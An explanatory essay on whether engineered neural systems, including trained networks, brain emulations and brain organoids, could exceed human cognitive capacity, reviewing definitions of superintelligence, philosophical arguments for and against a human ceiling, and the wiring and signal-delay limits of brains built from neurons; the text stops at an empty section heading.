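# Could engineered neural systems exceed human cognitive capacity, and what would follow?

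## What would it mean for a built neural system to exceed human cognition?

An engineered neural system is a network of neurons, or of units loosely modelled on them, that people build to process information. Engineers can train such a network as a computer program, simulate a biological brain, or grow living neurons in a laboratory and wire them to electronics. Researchers have asked whether each of these routes could one day produce a system that thinks better than people do. The answer depends partly on what a neuron does and partly on what "better" means, since a pocket calculator is better than any person at long division but is not considered a superior mind.

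### Neurons, synapses and their artificial counterparts

A neuron is a cell that specialises in passing signals. Branching fibres called dendrites collect input from other neurons, and a longer fibre called the axon carries the output. The cell keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. Incoming signals push that voltage up or down, and if it crosses a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down the axon.

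The axon ends at synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another. At most synapses, a narrow gap separates the two cells. When a spike arrives, the sending cell releases a chemical (a neurotransmitter) that crosses the gap and binds to receptors on the receiving neuron, making it more or less likely to fire, depending on the type of synapse. Synapses also strengthen or weaken with use, and neuroscientists consider these changes a main physical basis of learning and memory.

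A unit in an artificial neural network does something much simpler. It takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The weights and constants are the network's parameters. During training, a procedure called backpropagation calculates how much each parameter contributed to the network's error on an example, and the program then adjusts each one slightly to reduce that error. A weight resembles a synapse in one respect, since it sets how strongly one element affects the next, and learning consists of changing it.

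The likeness does not go much further, and equating one artificial unit with one neuron greatly underestimates the neuron. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) describes dendrites as a bank of filters, where signals from distant branches arrive later and weaker than signals from near ones. NMDA receptors open fully only if neurotransmitter arrives while the membrane is already excited, so a single branch can respond to the timing and order of its inputs. Modellers needed an artificial network with five to eight hidden layers to imitate the input and output of one cortical neuron, but only one hidden layer when they removed the NMDA effects.

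A machine may not need all that machinery to think. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought it likely that simple standardised elements could replace neurons without making the whole system less intelligent. The later success of trained networks, whose units are very simple, counts in favour of this view.

### Three ways to build one

The first route is to train an artificial neural network. Its designers choose how the units are arranged and how the network is trained, but they do not program its skills directly. The network develops those skills as training adjusts its parameters, which usually start at random values, over enormous numbers of examples. The language models behind today's chatbots are trained this way, and networks of this kind now produce research-level mathematics. Such a network does not have to work the way a brain does.

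A simulated brain starts from biology instead. The discussion notes in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* describe replicating a human brain in great detail by mapping its neurons and their connections, translating them into equations, and running the equations on a computer. Such a brain emulation would have to be accurate enough to reproduce what a particular brain does, whereas a spiking simulation has model neurons that exchange brief pulses as real ones do but may do nothing useful as a whole. How much detail an emulation needs is a long-standing question. Bostrom considered simulating every neuron individually, and also replacing blocks of a thousand neurons with equivalents that need less computation. The first approach would require a thousand times as much computing power as the second.

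The third route uses living neurons. Biologists reprogram adult cells, often from skin or blood, into induced pluripotent stem cells, which can develop into almost any tissue. They then use chemical signals to guide these cells to become neurons. The cells form a flat neural culture when spread over a surface, but if left to grow in three dimensions they organise themselves into a brain organoid, a small clump that shares some features with a developing brain. *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* dates the first report of human brain organoids grown from these stem cells to 2013.

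To compute with this tissue, researchers place it on a microelectrode array, a chip whose electrodes stimulate neurons and record their spikes. *Playing Brains* describes DishBrain, a system with roughly a million cortical cells on each array. The team designated one region of the chip as sensory and another as motor. A program turned the state of a video game into electrical pulses at the sensory region, read the firing in the motor region as a command to move a paddle, and then signalled success or failure back to the cells. Cultures in such loops have learned simple games. Researchers trying to do the same and more with organoids call their programme organoid intelligence.

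### The human reference figures

Comparisons with the human brain usually start from four numbers.

| Quantity | Usual figure |
|---|---|
| Neurons | about 86 billion |
| Synapses | roughly 100 trillion |
| Power | about 20 watts |
| Volume | about 1,400 cubic centimetres |

The widely cited count of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is uncertain. It comes from a 2009 study of four male brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that those brains varied so much that the study can only place the average between about 73 and 99 billion, at 95% confidence. A second study used the same method on five women's brains and gave a range of about 61 to 73 billion, which barely overlaps the first. Roberto Lent, whose group ran the second study, still defended the usual number in a reply, *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). The dispute matters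 to anatomists but much less for comparisons with machines or organoids, where the numbers tend to differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

The number of neurons in a brain is a limited measure of its cognitive capacity, because where the neurons are and how they connect evidently matter a great deal. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human total. But 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain with a large role in movement. In people, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, about 16 billion neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that handles much of reasoning and language.

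Researchers estimate the number of synapses in the brain by multiplying the number of neurons by an average number of connections, which varies from study to study. Talavera and Ulmann (2025), in *Brain Organoid Computing*, give about 100 trillion, while Bostrom's older inputs (100 billion neurons with 5,000 synapses each) come to 500 trillion. Estimates of the brain's physical properties vary less. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* puts its power at 15 to 25 watts and its volume at about 1,350 cubic centimetres, close to the rounded values in the table.

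### Which tasks, and which humans?

A claim that a system exceeds human cognition has to specify the tasks. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, played chess better than any human but could do nothing else. The broadest claim is superiority at virtually everything. Most claims fall between these extremes, and their meaning depends heavily on which tasks are chosen. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that a result is only as general as the set of tasks behind it, and that the party making the claim picks the set.

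One remedy is to fix the set in advance. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes its list from a psychological theory of human abilities, such as induction and associative memory, and compares machines with a well-educated adult on each. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine with roughly human breadth of ability.) *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the human yardstick. It argues that human intelligence is itself a bundle of specialised skills that evolution happened to favour, so the best machines need not share its profile and should be measured by how fast they learn new skills. That may be sound advice for engineers, but it helps less in judging whether a machine exceeds people, because that requires a comparison with people.

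Whether a system exceeds human cognition depends as much on which people it is compared with as on the tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists the thresholds of a widely used scale that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023. A "competent" system matches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, the next two levels match the 90th and 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms every individual. Even the top level compares systems only with individuals, but people do their hardest thinking in groups. No single person could have designed a modern airliner or sequenced the human genome.

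*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a much higher bar for superintelligence. The system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The hypothetical experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem. The paper uses "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. A machine that equalled the best specialist in every field would fall between these two levels, even though no person has ever had that range of ability.

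Tests measure performance, but the claim concerns capacity. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". A system can therefore have a capability and still fail a test of it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test of understanding other people's mistaken beliefs because the question's wording confused her. A language model may fail the same test because it cannot answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show that it has the right one. A system can also pass a test without having the capability, for instance when the answers were in its training data.

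The first error is especially likely with living tissue, because an electrode array records only a fraction of the cells' activity, so a poor score may reflect the electrodes rather than the tissue. Still, a capacity remains a hypothesis until someone can demonstrate it, and it seems fair to give it little weight until then.

### Bostrom's definition and his three forms

The most widely quoted definition of superintelligence, from Bostrom's 2014 book of that name, is an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Erler and Müller, 2025, *AI as IA*). Bostrom left open how it would be built, but his 1998 paper had named "cultured cortical tissue" alongside digital computers as a possible material, so the idea has covered all three routes from the start.

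*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that Bostrom seems to treat intelligence as a single quantity by which one could rank every possible agent. The objection matters for a system that is far ahead of people in some fields and behind in others, because the verdict depends on how one weighs the fields. It is weaker against the definition itself, because a system that is well ahead in virtually every domain comes out ahead under almost any weighting.

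Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. His example, which Milan repeats in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), is a brain emulation running at ten thousand times biological speed. It could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, since four hours at that speed would contain about four and a half years of thinking.

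A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. Leo and Pablo, in *Collective superintelligence*, require its performance across many very general domains to vastly outstrip that of any existing cognitive system, which excludes today's companies and universities. An example would be millions of copies of one trained network that split a research programme and pool what they learn. This form suits work that divides into parts, but helps less with tasks such as searching the internet for a fact. According to the reading-group notes in *Superintelligence 5*, a person working at ten times normal speed finds the fact ten times sooner, whereas ten ordinary people searching side by side gain only a little.

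A quality superintelligence would think at least as fast as a person and would also do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice. The usual analogy is with chimpanzees. A troop of them could not prove a theorem in geometry even with more members or more time, and a quality superintelligence might stand to people roughly as people stand to chimpanzees. For example, it might immediately grasp a theory with too many interacting parts for any human to hold in mind. This form is the hardest of the three to specify, because any example is by definition beyond what people can do. Bostrom also argued that each form could eventually create the others, so in the long run the differences between them might matter less than reaching any one of them.

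### Cognitive capacity is not consciousness

Bostrom deliberately defines superintelligence without specifying whether it would have experiences. Cognitive capacity is what a system can work out, learn and do, while consciousness is having experiences, such as pain. A system could plausibly have much of one and little or none of the other. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, but hardly anyone thinks it felt pleasure at winning. A newborn baby can solve very few problems but almost certainly feels pain.

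Writing on organoids often blurs the line between cognitive capacity and consciousness. Kagan and colleagues, who built DishBrain, reported in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* that their cultures displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior". The word "sentient" started a dispute that still affects the field. *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications*, a legal analysis, counts a "more developed cognitive capacity" as one of three types of consciousness, alongside bare sensation and the experience of pleasure and pain.

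Vocabulary explains some of this. *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* notes that some writers call anything that responds to stimuli sentient, including plants, while others reserve the word for beings with good and bad experiences. The material probably explains more. An organoid consists of the same kind of tissue that produces consciousness in people, so any sign of ability in it looks like a sign of consciousness. Researchers can also measure learning but have no agreed test for experience, so it is tempting to use learning as a proxy for experience.

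Talavera and Ulmann argue that organoids may be slightly conscious according to integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system's parts form a unified whole. They cite experiments on learning as evidence, but the theory measures integration, and a system can be integrated without learning anything. They also note that other researchers dispute the theory.

Consciousness and cognitive capacity may still be related. On some theories, consciousness consists in making information available across the whole brain, which might well make a system more capable. But a score on a game does not establish that link, which needs its own argument. The distinction also matters in practice, because a system could have dangerous abilities without feeling anything, and neural tissue that could never exceed a mouse's cognitive abilities might still be able to suffer.

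## Is there any reason to think human cognition is a ceiling?

Humans are the most capable thinkers that evolution has produced on Earth, but that does not make them the most capable possible. Philosophers were arguing about whether a machine could think better than humans long before anyone could test the idea. David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) gives one of the most careful arguments that it could. The paper sets out the argument as premises and conclusions, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

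### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers gives two separate reasons to expect machines with human-level intelligence. One starts from the brain:

1. The human brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts interact according to laws.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine.
3. An emulation of it would have human-level intelligence.

The other starts from evolution:

4. Evolution produced human-level intelligence by mechanical means, without miracles.
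5. If evolution could do that, engineers can too.

A final premise leads past the human level:

6. People will reach human-level intelligence by an extendible method, which is one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems, or by a method that soon leads to an extendible one.

If these premises hold, people will be able to build a system more intelligent than any human. Chalmers expected them to do so within centuries, unless disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention stopped them.

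The claim that the brain is a machine fits everything biologists know about other organs. Someone could still hold that a nonphysical mind steers the neurons in a way no one can copy. Chalmers, who is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, sees little evidence for this strong form but does not consider the matter entirely settled.

Chalmers argues that people could emulate the brain, because one can simulate physical processes as closely as one likes, and a good enough simulation of the brain's smallest parts would reproduce the brain. That makes emulation possible in principle, but no computer comes close to tracking every particle in a brain, so whether it is practical depends on how much detail an emulation can leave out. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block object that an emulation might behave exactly like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside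 by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, which is also what matters for comparing cognitive capacity.

The evolutionary argument is that engineers should be able to produce human-level intelligence much faster than evolution did, because they have foresight and evolution does not. This argument does not depend on copying a brain. Its weak point is that evolution may have succeeded by luck. Anyone who asks how intelligence arose must live on a planet where it did, however rare such planets are, so our existence shows that human-level intelligence is possible but is little evidence of how hard it is to produce. Crows and octopuses both solve problems well, and their ancestors diverged from ours more than 300 million years ago. This is some evidence that luck was not the only factor, although only one lineage reached the human level.

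The premise about extendible methods matters most for whether there is a ceiling, and the three routes differ in how well they satisfy it. Chalmers gives sexual reproduction as an example of a method that is not obviously extendible. It reliably produces human-level intelligence, but improving the method does not produce geniuses. Emulation has a similar problem, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. To exceed the human level, developers would have to run the emulation faster, run many copies together, or alter the copied brain.

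Trained networks fit the premise best because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. It is less clear whether living tissue fits. Researchers can grow more of it, but more neurons alone don't guarantee greater scientific ability, since elephants have three times as many as humans. Chalmers also expected any system with a biological core to be limited in speed and perhaps in architecture.

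Chalmers argues that human intelligence is probably not a peak, whether that means the highest level possible or a level that no series of small improvements can surpass. Minds can vary in an enormous number of ways, so a dead end in every direction at once is unlikely. Designers can also jump to a quite different design, while evolution has to move in small steps. This is a plausibility argument, not a proof, but later developments support it. Trained networks are designed very differently from the brain, and they have already passed people in some fields, including parts of research mathematics.

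### What evolution was selecting for

A related argument looks at why human brains are the way they are:

1. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more surviving offspring, and favours intellect only where it helps with that.
2. Human brains evolved under tight limits of birth, food and time.
3. Engineers do not face the same limits.

If so, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the human brain to be the best possible instrument for thinking.

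The first premise is standard biology. An ancestor who could find water, read other people's intentions and raise children would have gained little from being able to prove theorems. Writing is only 5,000 years old, about 200 generations, so selection has had little time to adapt brains to mathematics or science. People do both with abilities that evolved mostly for other purposes.

Human brain evolution faced real limits, although biologists disagree about how each one works. A baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis, and a newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size. Some anthropologists think the energy a pregnant mother can supply, rather than the width of her pelvis, determines when birth happens, but that would also be a limit. The adult brain is about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, a heavy burden for people who often went hungry.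 Time was also a limit, because brain volume in the human lineage roughly tripled in about three million years, which is brief by evolutionary standards. Nothing suggests that the process stopped because it had reached an optimum.

Bostrom concludes from the timing that people are probably close to the minimum intelligence that a technological civilisation requires, because a species would start building one as soon as it was clever enough. This seems right for biological evolution, but cultural knowledge also had to accumulate before civilisation could begin, which may explain part of the delay.

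The premise about engineers needs the most care. The human pelvis does not limit the size of a data centre, which can also draw millions of times as much power as a brain. But removing a limit helps only if that limit was holding intellect back, and a larger brain made of neurons would have other physical problems, such as slower communication between distant parts. The argument gives good reason to expect that cognition can exceed the human level, but it does not establish by how much.

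### Could minds be beyond any machine?

Some philosophers deny that a machine could match a person. Their best-known argument uses a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any formal system F that can handle basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true.

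The philosopher J. R. Lucas used this against machines in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument. In outline:

1. Any machine that does mathematics is equivalent to some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its own sentence G.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that the machine cannot.

The standard objection is to the third step. Gödel's reasoning establishes that G is true *if* F is consistent, and F itself can normally prove that conditional statement. To assert G outright, the mathematician also has to know that F is consistent. If F were complex enough to match a human mathematician, nobody could tell that just by inspecting it. Even experts misjudge much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, built his life's work on axioms that seemed sound until Bertrand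 Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902.

Lucas answered that people can reasonably consider themselves consistent, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, whereas people reject many statements and correct the contradictions they notice. But a machine can also make mistakes and correct them. Its overall behaviour need not match any consistent formal system, and if it does not, Gödel's theorem does not apply to it in the way the argument requires.

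Even if the argument worked, it would rule out only some machines. Penrose holds that the brain is a physical system that relies on quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that an engineered mind need not be an ordinary computer, so engineers could try to use the same processes. Living neurons in a dish would presumably have them already.

The entrepreneur and scientist Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue from complexity instead. Their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, has a central argument with two premises:

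1. Human intelligence is a capacity of a complex dynamic system, the human nervous system.
2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would let it run on a computer.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Landgrebe and Smith support the second by pointing out that complex systems keep changing their own behaviour, depend heavily on context and do not settle into a stable pattern, so samples of their past behaviour do not reliably predict their future behaviour. They apply this to conversation as well as to brains, and conclude that a machine trained on past conversations could not handle new ones as people do.

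Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody has equations that describe a whole brain. Ozkirli (2025) makes a related but more cautious argument in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping*, that complexity may prevent neuroscientists from ever matching behaviour to measurements of the brain. But predicting or explaining a system is different from building one that works as well. Meteorologists cannot forecast the exact weather two months ahead, yet their models produce storms that develop much as real ones do. Likewise, an emulated brain would have to think as well as the original, but would not need to have exactly the same thoughts. Trained networks do not need a model of the brain, and their success in conversations on unfamiliar subjects is direct evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion about language. The argument from missing equations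 also does not apply to living tissue, because nobody needs equations to grow neurons.

### The theorem that human-like behaviour is unlearnable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) raise a more recent objection in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that thinking is computation and that some program could behave like a person, but argue that nobody could find such a program by machine learning in a realistic amount of time. They present this as a mathematical theorem.

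The theorem concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw error-free examples from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. Both are encoded as binary strings, and n is the length of s. The engineer may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, but must produce a program A no longer than a fixed limit K.

The standard for success is very low. If B is the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ the set of human-like ones in situation s, then random guessing succeeds with probability |Bₛ|/|B|. The program only has to do slightly better:

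Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The method may also fail most of the time, as long as it finds such a program with probability at least δ(n). Both ε and δ can be tiny, but they must not shrink faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed number d. For example, if situations are 1,000 bits long and d = 2, an advantage of one in a million would be enough.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no method can do this in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of n. They argue by contradiction, using a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input is a stream of samples, each a string x with a label y of 0 or 1. Either some program of at most a given size always predicts y correctly, or no program within that size does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to tell which. If a fast learning method existed, one could run it several times on these samples, treating each x as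 a situation and each y as a behaviour, and test the best resulting program on fresh samples. If that program clearly beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, but the problem is known to be intractable, so the fast learning method cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues infer from this that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that differs from people in a vast number of situations, even if it looks impressive.

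The flaw is in what D stands for. The samples in Perfect-vs-Chance have nothing to do with people, so the proof works only if the learning method must succeed on any distribution for which a short enough program exists. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, points out that human behaviour is a particular, highly structured distribution; chess players' moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. It has been well known since the 1980s that some arbitrary patterns are unlearnable, but it does not follow that human behaviour is one of them.

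Guerzhoy shows that the mathematics of the proof stays the same if "AGI" is replaced with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a standard collection of labelled photographs. The proof would then show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, although neural networks were already classifying them well in 2012. They succeed partly because of their inductive bias, a built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. Image networks, for example, look for the same local features everywhere in a picture.

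A defender could say that human behaviour does include arbitrary patterns, since a person with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm. Guerzhoy replies that people may in practice use only algorithms close to known ones, and that learning becomes easier if the data include the worked steps or the computer code. Some human outputs are unpredictable, such as a message encrypted with a secret random key, but failing to predict those would not make a machine less intelligent. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that machine learning can reach human-level intelligence.

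The theorem is narrower still because of the size limit K. Its hardness comes from Hirahara (2022), *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*. In Hirahara's hard cases, whenever a perfect short program exists, the label depends only on whether the sum of certain bits is odd or even. Gaussian elimination, a textbook method, quickly finds a program that fits such data. The hard problem is deciding whether a very short program would also fit. An engineer with room for a somewhat longer program could therefore learn these patterns easily, and AI developers do not insist on the shortest possible program. Other results show that learning is hard even without a size limit, but they need assumptions from cryptography and concern patterns in general, with no special connection to human behaviour.

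The theorem also depends on an unproved assumption about computational complexity. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and a problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Hirahara proved that the learning problem is NP-hard under randomised reductions, which may use random numbers to translate one problem into another quickly. The theorem rules out fast learning only if some NP problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, even one that uses random numbers. Most computer scientists believe this assumption, which is slightly stronger than the conjecture that P does not equal NP because it also excludes randomised algorithms.

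According to Aaronson (2026), an OpenAI model refuted a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in October 2026. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard NP problem about making a logical formula true, requires time that grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. The algorithm that refuted it has a running time that grows roughly like exp(n/√log n). This is still very far from polynomial. For a formula with a million variables, ignoring constants, the exponent drops from one million to about 270,000. The theorem's formal statement does not use the hypothesis and is unaffected, and P versus NP remains open. But the refutation weakens the broader idea that an NP-hard problem must take exponential time, which would have supported the paper's stronger language about errors in "exponentially many situations".

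*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) offers a further reply, based on the fact that physical processes on Earth produced human minds. If producing them is intractable unless P equals NP, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. Anyone who finds the second option hard to believe should not simply assume that P and NP differ when arguing about minds. The reply is suggestive but less decisive than it looks, because complexity theory describes how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, while evolution produced minds of one particular size.

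Even a sound proof would not establish a ceiling, because it would concern imitating people, not surpassing them. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without playing like a human. The theorem also does not cover a learner that gets feedback by checking its own results, or an emulation made by scanning a brain, which would draw on far more information than samples of behaviour provide.

### Are people already universal thinkers?

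The physicist David Deutsch takes almost the opposite view to Lucas and Penrose. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. He builds on the fact that a computer with a few basic operations and enough memory can compute anything that any other computer can. In his view, human thought made a similar jump to universality and there is no higher level to reach, so a machine could surpass people only in speed and memory.

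Deutsch's case that people can understand everything is a conjecture, but it has some support. People have come to understand quantum mechanics and the interiors of stars, which played no part in their evolution, and nobody can point to an explanation that humans have proved unable to grasp. However, people would have trouble recognising such an explanation, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence. Being capable of universal computation does not show that people can understand everything either, because someone could execute a program by hand, one step at a time, without understanding what it does.

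Even if Deutsch is right, machines could still far outperform people in practice. If a chess program performs ten billion simple operations to choose a move, a person could do the same calculation with pencil and paper, but at ten seconds per operation, without sleep, it would take more than 3,000 years. Bostrom's brain emulation that writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon differs from the original brain only in speed, so Deutsch's view allows it, along with a million copies working together. His view does rule out a quality superintelligence whose ideas people could never follow, however long they had. But that is less reassuring for people competing with a machine, because they would not have unlimited time to catch up.

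Working memory also limits human thought. A person can write down all the parts of a theory but can think about only a few at once. A machine without that limit might find explanations that people could check but would be very unlikely to discover.

### One scale or many

Chalmers's argument at first treats intelligence as a single quantity. There is some evidence for this in people, since those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Many researchers attribute this pattern to a general factor called *g*, though critics regard *g* as a statistical artefact. Whichever view is right, a machine can have one ability without the others that usually accompany it in people, as Deep Blue did with chess.

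Chalmers therefore restates the argument without ranking all minds on a single scale. It needs only two capacities, G and H. G is something that people can build machines to do better than they do, such as programming, and that also helps those machines build still better successors. H is a capacity that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. The two need only be weakly linked, so that for any level of H, some level of G is high enough to guarantee it in at least one type of system. If so, a large enough increase in G would also bring H past the human level. This leaves open whether self-improvement would keep increasing G.

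How far a given cognitive capacity H depends on another capacity G is an open question, and it probably varies. Chalmers suggests that intelligence might correlate closely with the capacity to calculate and less closely with wisdom. If so, a machine could program far better than people and still give worse advice than a sensible friend.

Having many scales also makes a general ceiling harder to defend, because it has to be defended separately for each capacity. This is easy for a few tasks. Noughts and crosses has so few positions that adults who know the game can play it perfectly, and no machine, however intelligent, can beat them. Nobody has given a comparable reason to think that people have reached the limit in science or engineering.

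## What limits the power of a brain made of neurons?

A brain made of neurons may not be able to exceed the human level, even if minds in general can. Neurons communicate through fibres that take up room and carry signals slowly. As a brain grows, the fibres fill a rising share of its volume and signals take longer to cross it. Several researchers have calculated that a brain built like ours would stop improving at two to three times its present size. Those estimates are less reliable than they seem, and only some of the limits behind them would apply to tissue grown outside a body.

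### Why wiring outgrows neurons

No large brain has a separate fibre from every unit to every other unit. A network of U units wired that way would need U(U − 1) fibres, so 10 units would need 90 and 20 would need 380. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, estimates that each processing module in the human cortex connects to about a thousand others, which is enough for a signal to travel between any two modules in about two steps.

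Sparse wiring also outgrows the neurons, and *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter*, by Zhang and Sejnowski, gives a geometric reason. Grey matter contains the cell bodies, dendrites and short local fibres. White matter consists mostly of long axons, many of them insulated with a fatty substance called myelin. If each piece of cortex sends out the same number of long axons regardless of brain size, the number of axons grows in proportion to the volume of grey matter, G. Their average length grows with the width of the brain, roughly as the cube root of G. White matter therefore grows as G × G^(1/3), or G^(4/3), minus a small correction because the cortex also gets thicker.

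Hofman's measurements of anthropoid primates (monkeys, apes and humans) follow a similar pattern. If V is the volume of the whole brain:

grey matter ∝ V^0.985

white matter ∝ V^1.241

Doubling the brain multiplies the grey matter by 2^0.985, or about 1.98, and the white matter by 2^1.241, or about 2.36, so each cubic centimetre of grey matter comes with 19% more white matter. White matter makes up 9% of the brain in the pygmy marmoset, a tiny monkey, and about 35% in humans. It would reach about half in a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres, according to the fitted curve.

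Even with this extra wiring, neurons in a larger brain connect to a smaller share of the others. Karbowski (2014), in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, found that a cubic centimetre of cortex contains about 500 billion synapses in small and large brains alike, so twice as much cortex has about twice as many synapses. But if the number of neurons also doubles, keeping each neuron linked to the same share of the others would require four times as many synapses.

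Brain scans of living and dead primates show that larger brains have direct connections between a smaller share of their regions. Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*, divided each hemisphere into 50 regions and traced the fibres between them. In the galago, a small nocturnal primate, 52% of the possible pairs of regions had a direct connection, compared with 31 to 37% in the great apes, including humans. Fibre tracing misses some connections and produces some false ones, and the study scanned only a few animals of most species, but a simpler measurement shows the same trend. The corpus callosum, the main bridge between the hemispheres, has a cross-section of one square centimetre for every 90 square centimetres of cortex in the galago, but only one for every 211 in humans. Hänggi, Fövenyi and colleagues (2014), in *The hypothesis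 of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size*, found a similar trend among 138 people. Larger brains had more connections within each hemisphere but only marginally more between the two.

### Distance and delay

Signals take longer to travel down a longer axon unless it also conducts faster. The main way to speed up a myelinated axon is to make it thicker. Its speed rises in proportion to its width, but its cross-sectional area rises with the square of its width, so doubling the speed quadruples the space it takes up. Widening an axon without myelin increases its speed even less. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, doubling such an axon's width doubles its energy use but speeds up its pulses by only about 40%.

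Large brains compromise by having a few fast axons and many slow ones. In *Functional Trade-Offs in White Matter Axonal Scaling* (2008), Wang, Shultz and colleagues compared species from shrews to whales and found that larger brains have more thick, myelinated axons. The fastest carry a signal across the cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds, but such axons are rare in people. In *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* (2014), Liewald, Miller and colleagues measured myelinated axons in three human brains and found widths of up to 9 micrometres, but averages below 1 micrometre in most samples. Signals typically travel at 5 metres per second for each micrometre of axon width, so a signal takes 4 milliseconds to travel 10 centimetres along an axon 5 micrometres wide, and 40 milliseconds along one 0.5 micrometres wide.

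How large could a network be if any neuron in it could connect directly to any other without much delay? Wen and Chklovskii (2005), in *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, worked this out from a few simple assumptions:

1. If each of n neurons can form a synapse with each of the others, the network needs room for about n² synapses. If one synapse has volume v, the whole network has a volume of about n²v.
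2. The typical distance between two neurons is about the cube root of that volume.
3. Thicker local fibres conduct faster but also push the neurons apart. The best compromise is a fibre about as wide as a synapse.

The speed of these thin fibres grows with the square root of their width, so the shortest possible average delay is roughly

t ≈ n^(2/3) × v^(1/6) / β

where β is a constant that relates speed to width. Wen and Chklovskii assumed that local circuits can tolerate a delay of about one millisecond, which is about as long as a spike lasts. That allows around 10,000 neurons, roughly the number in a cortical column, a small cylinder of cortex that many neuroscientists regard as a basic working unit. A thousand times as many neurons would have a hundred times the delay. If the whole human cortex had wiring of this kind, a typical signal would take several seconds to arrive.

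Real brains avoid this by combining dense local wiring with sparse long-distance wiring. If each of N neurons sends just one long axon to another part of the brain, the delay across the brain is about √N / B, where B is the speed gained per unit of axon width. The width itself doesn't affect the delay, because thicker axons enlarge the brain by the same factor as they speed up the signal. For the ten billion neurons that Wen and Chklovskii assumed for the human cortex, the delay is about 20 milliseconds, though they consider such estimates reliable only to within a factor of ten. Whatever the exact delay, doubling the number of neurons makes it about 41% longer, and the network doesn't suddenly stop working at any particular size.

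### Three proposed ceilings

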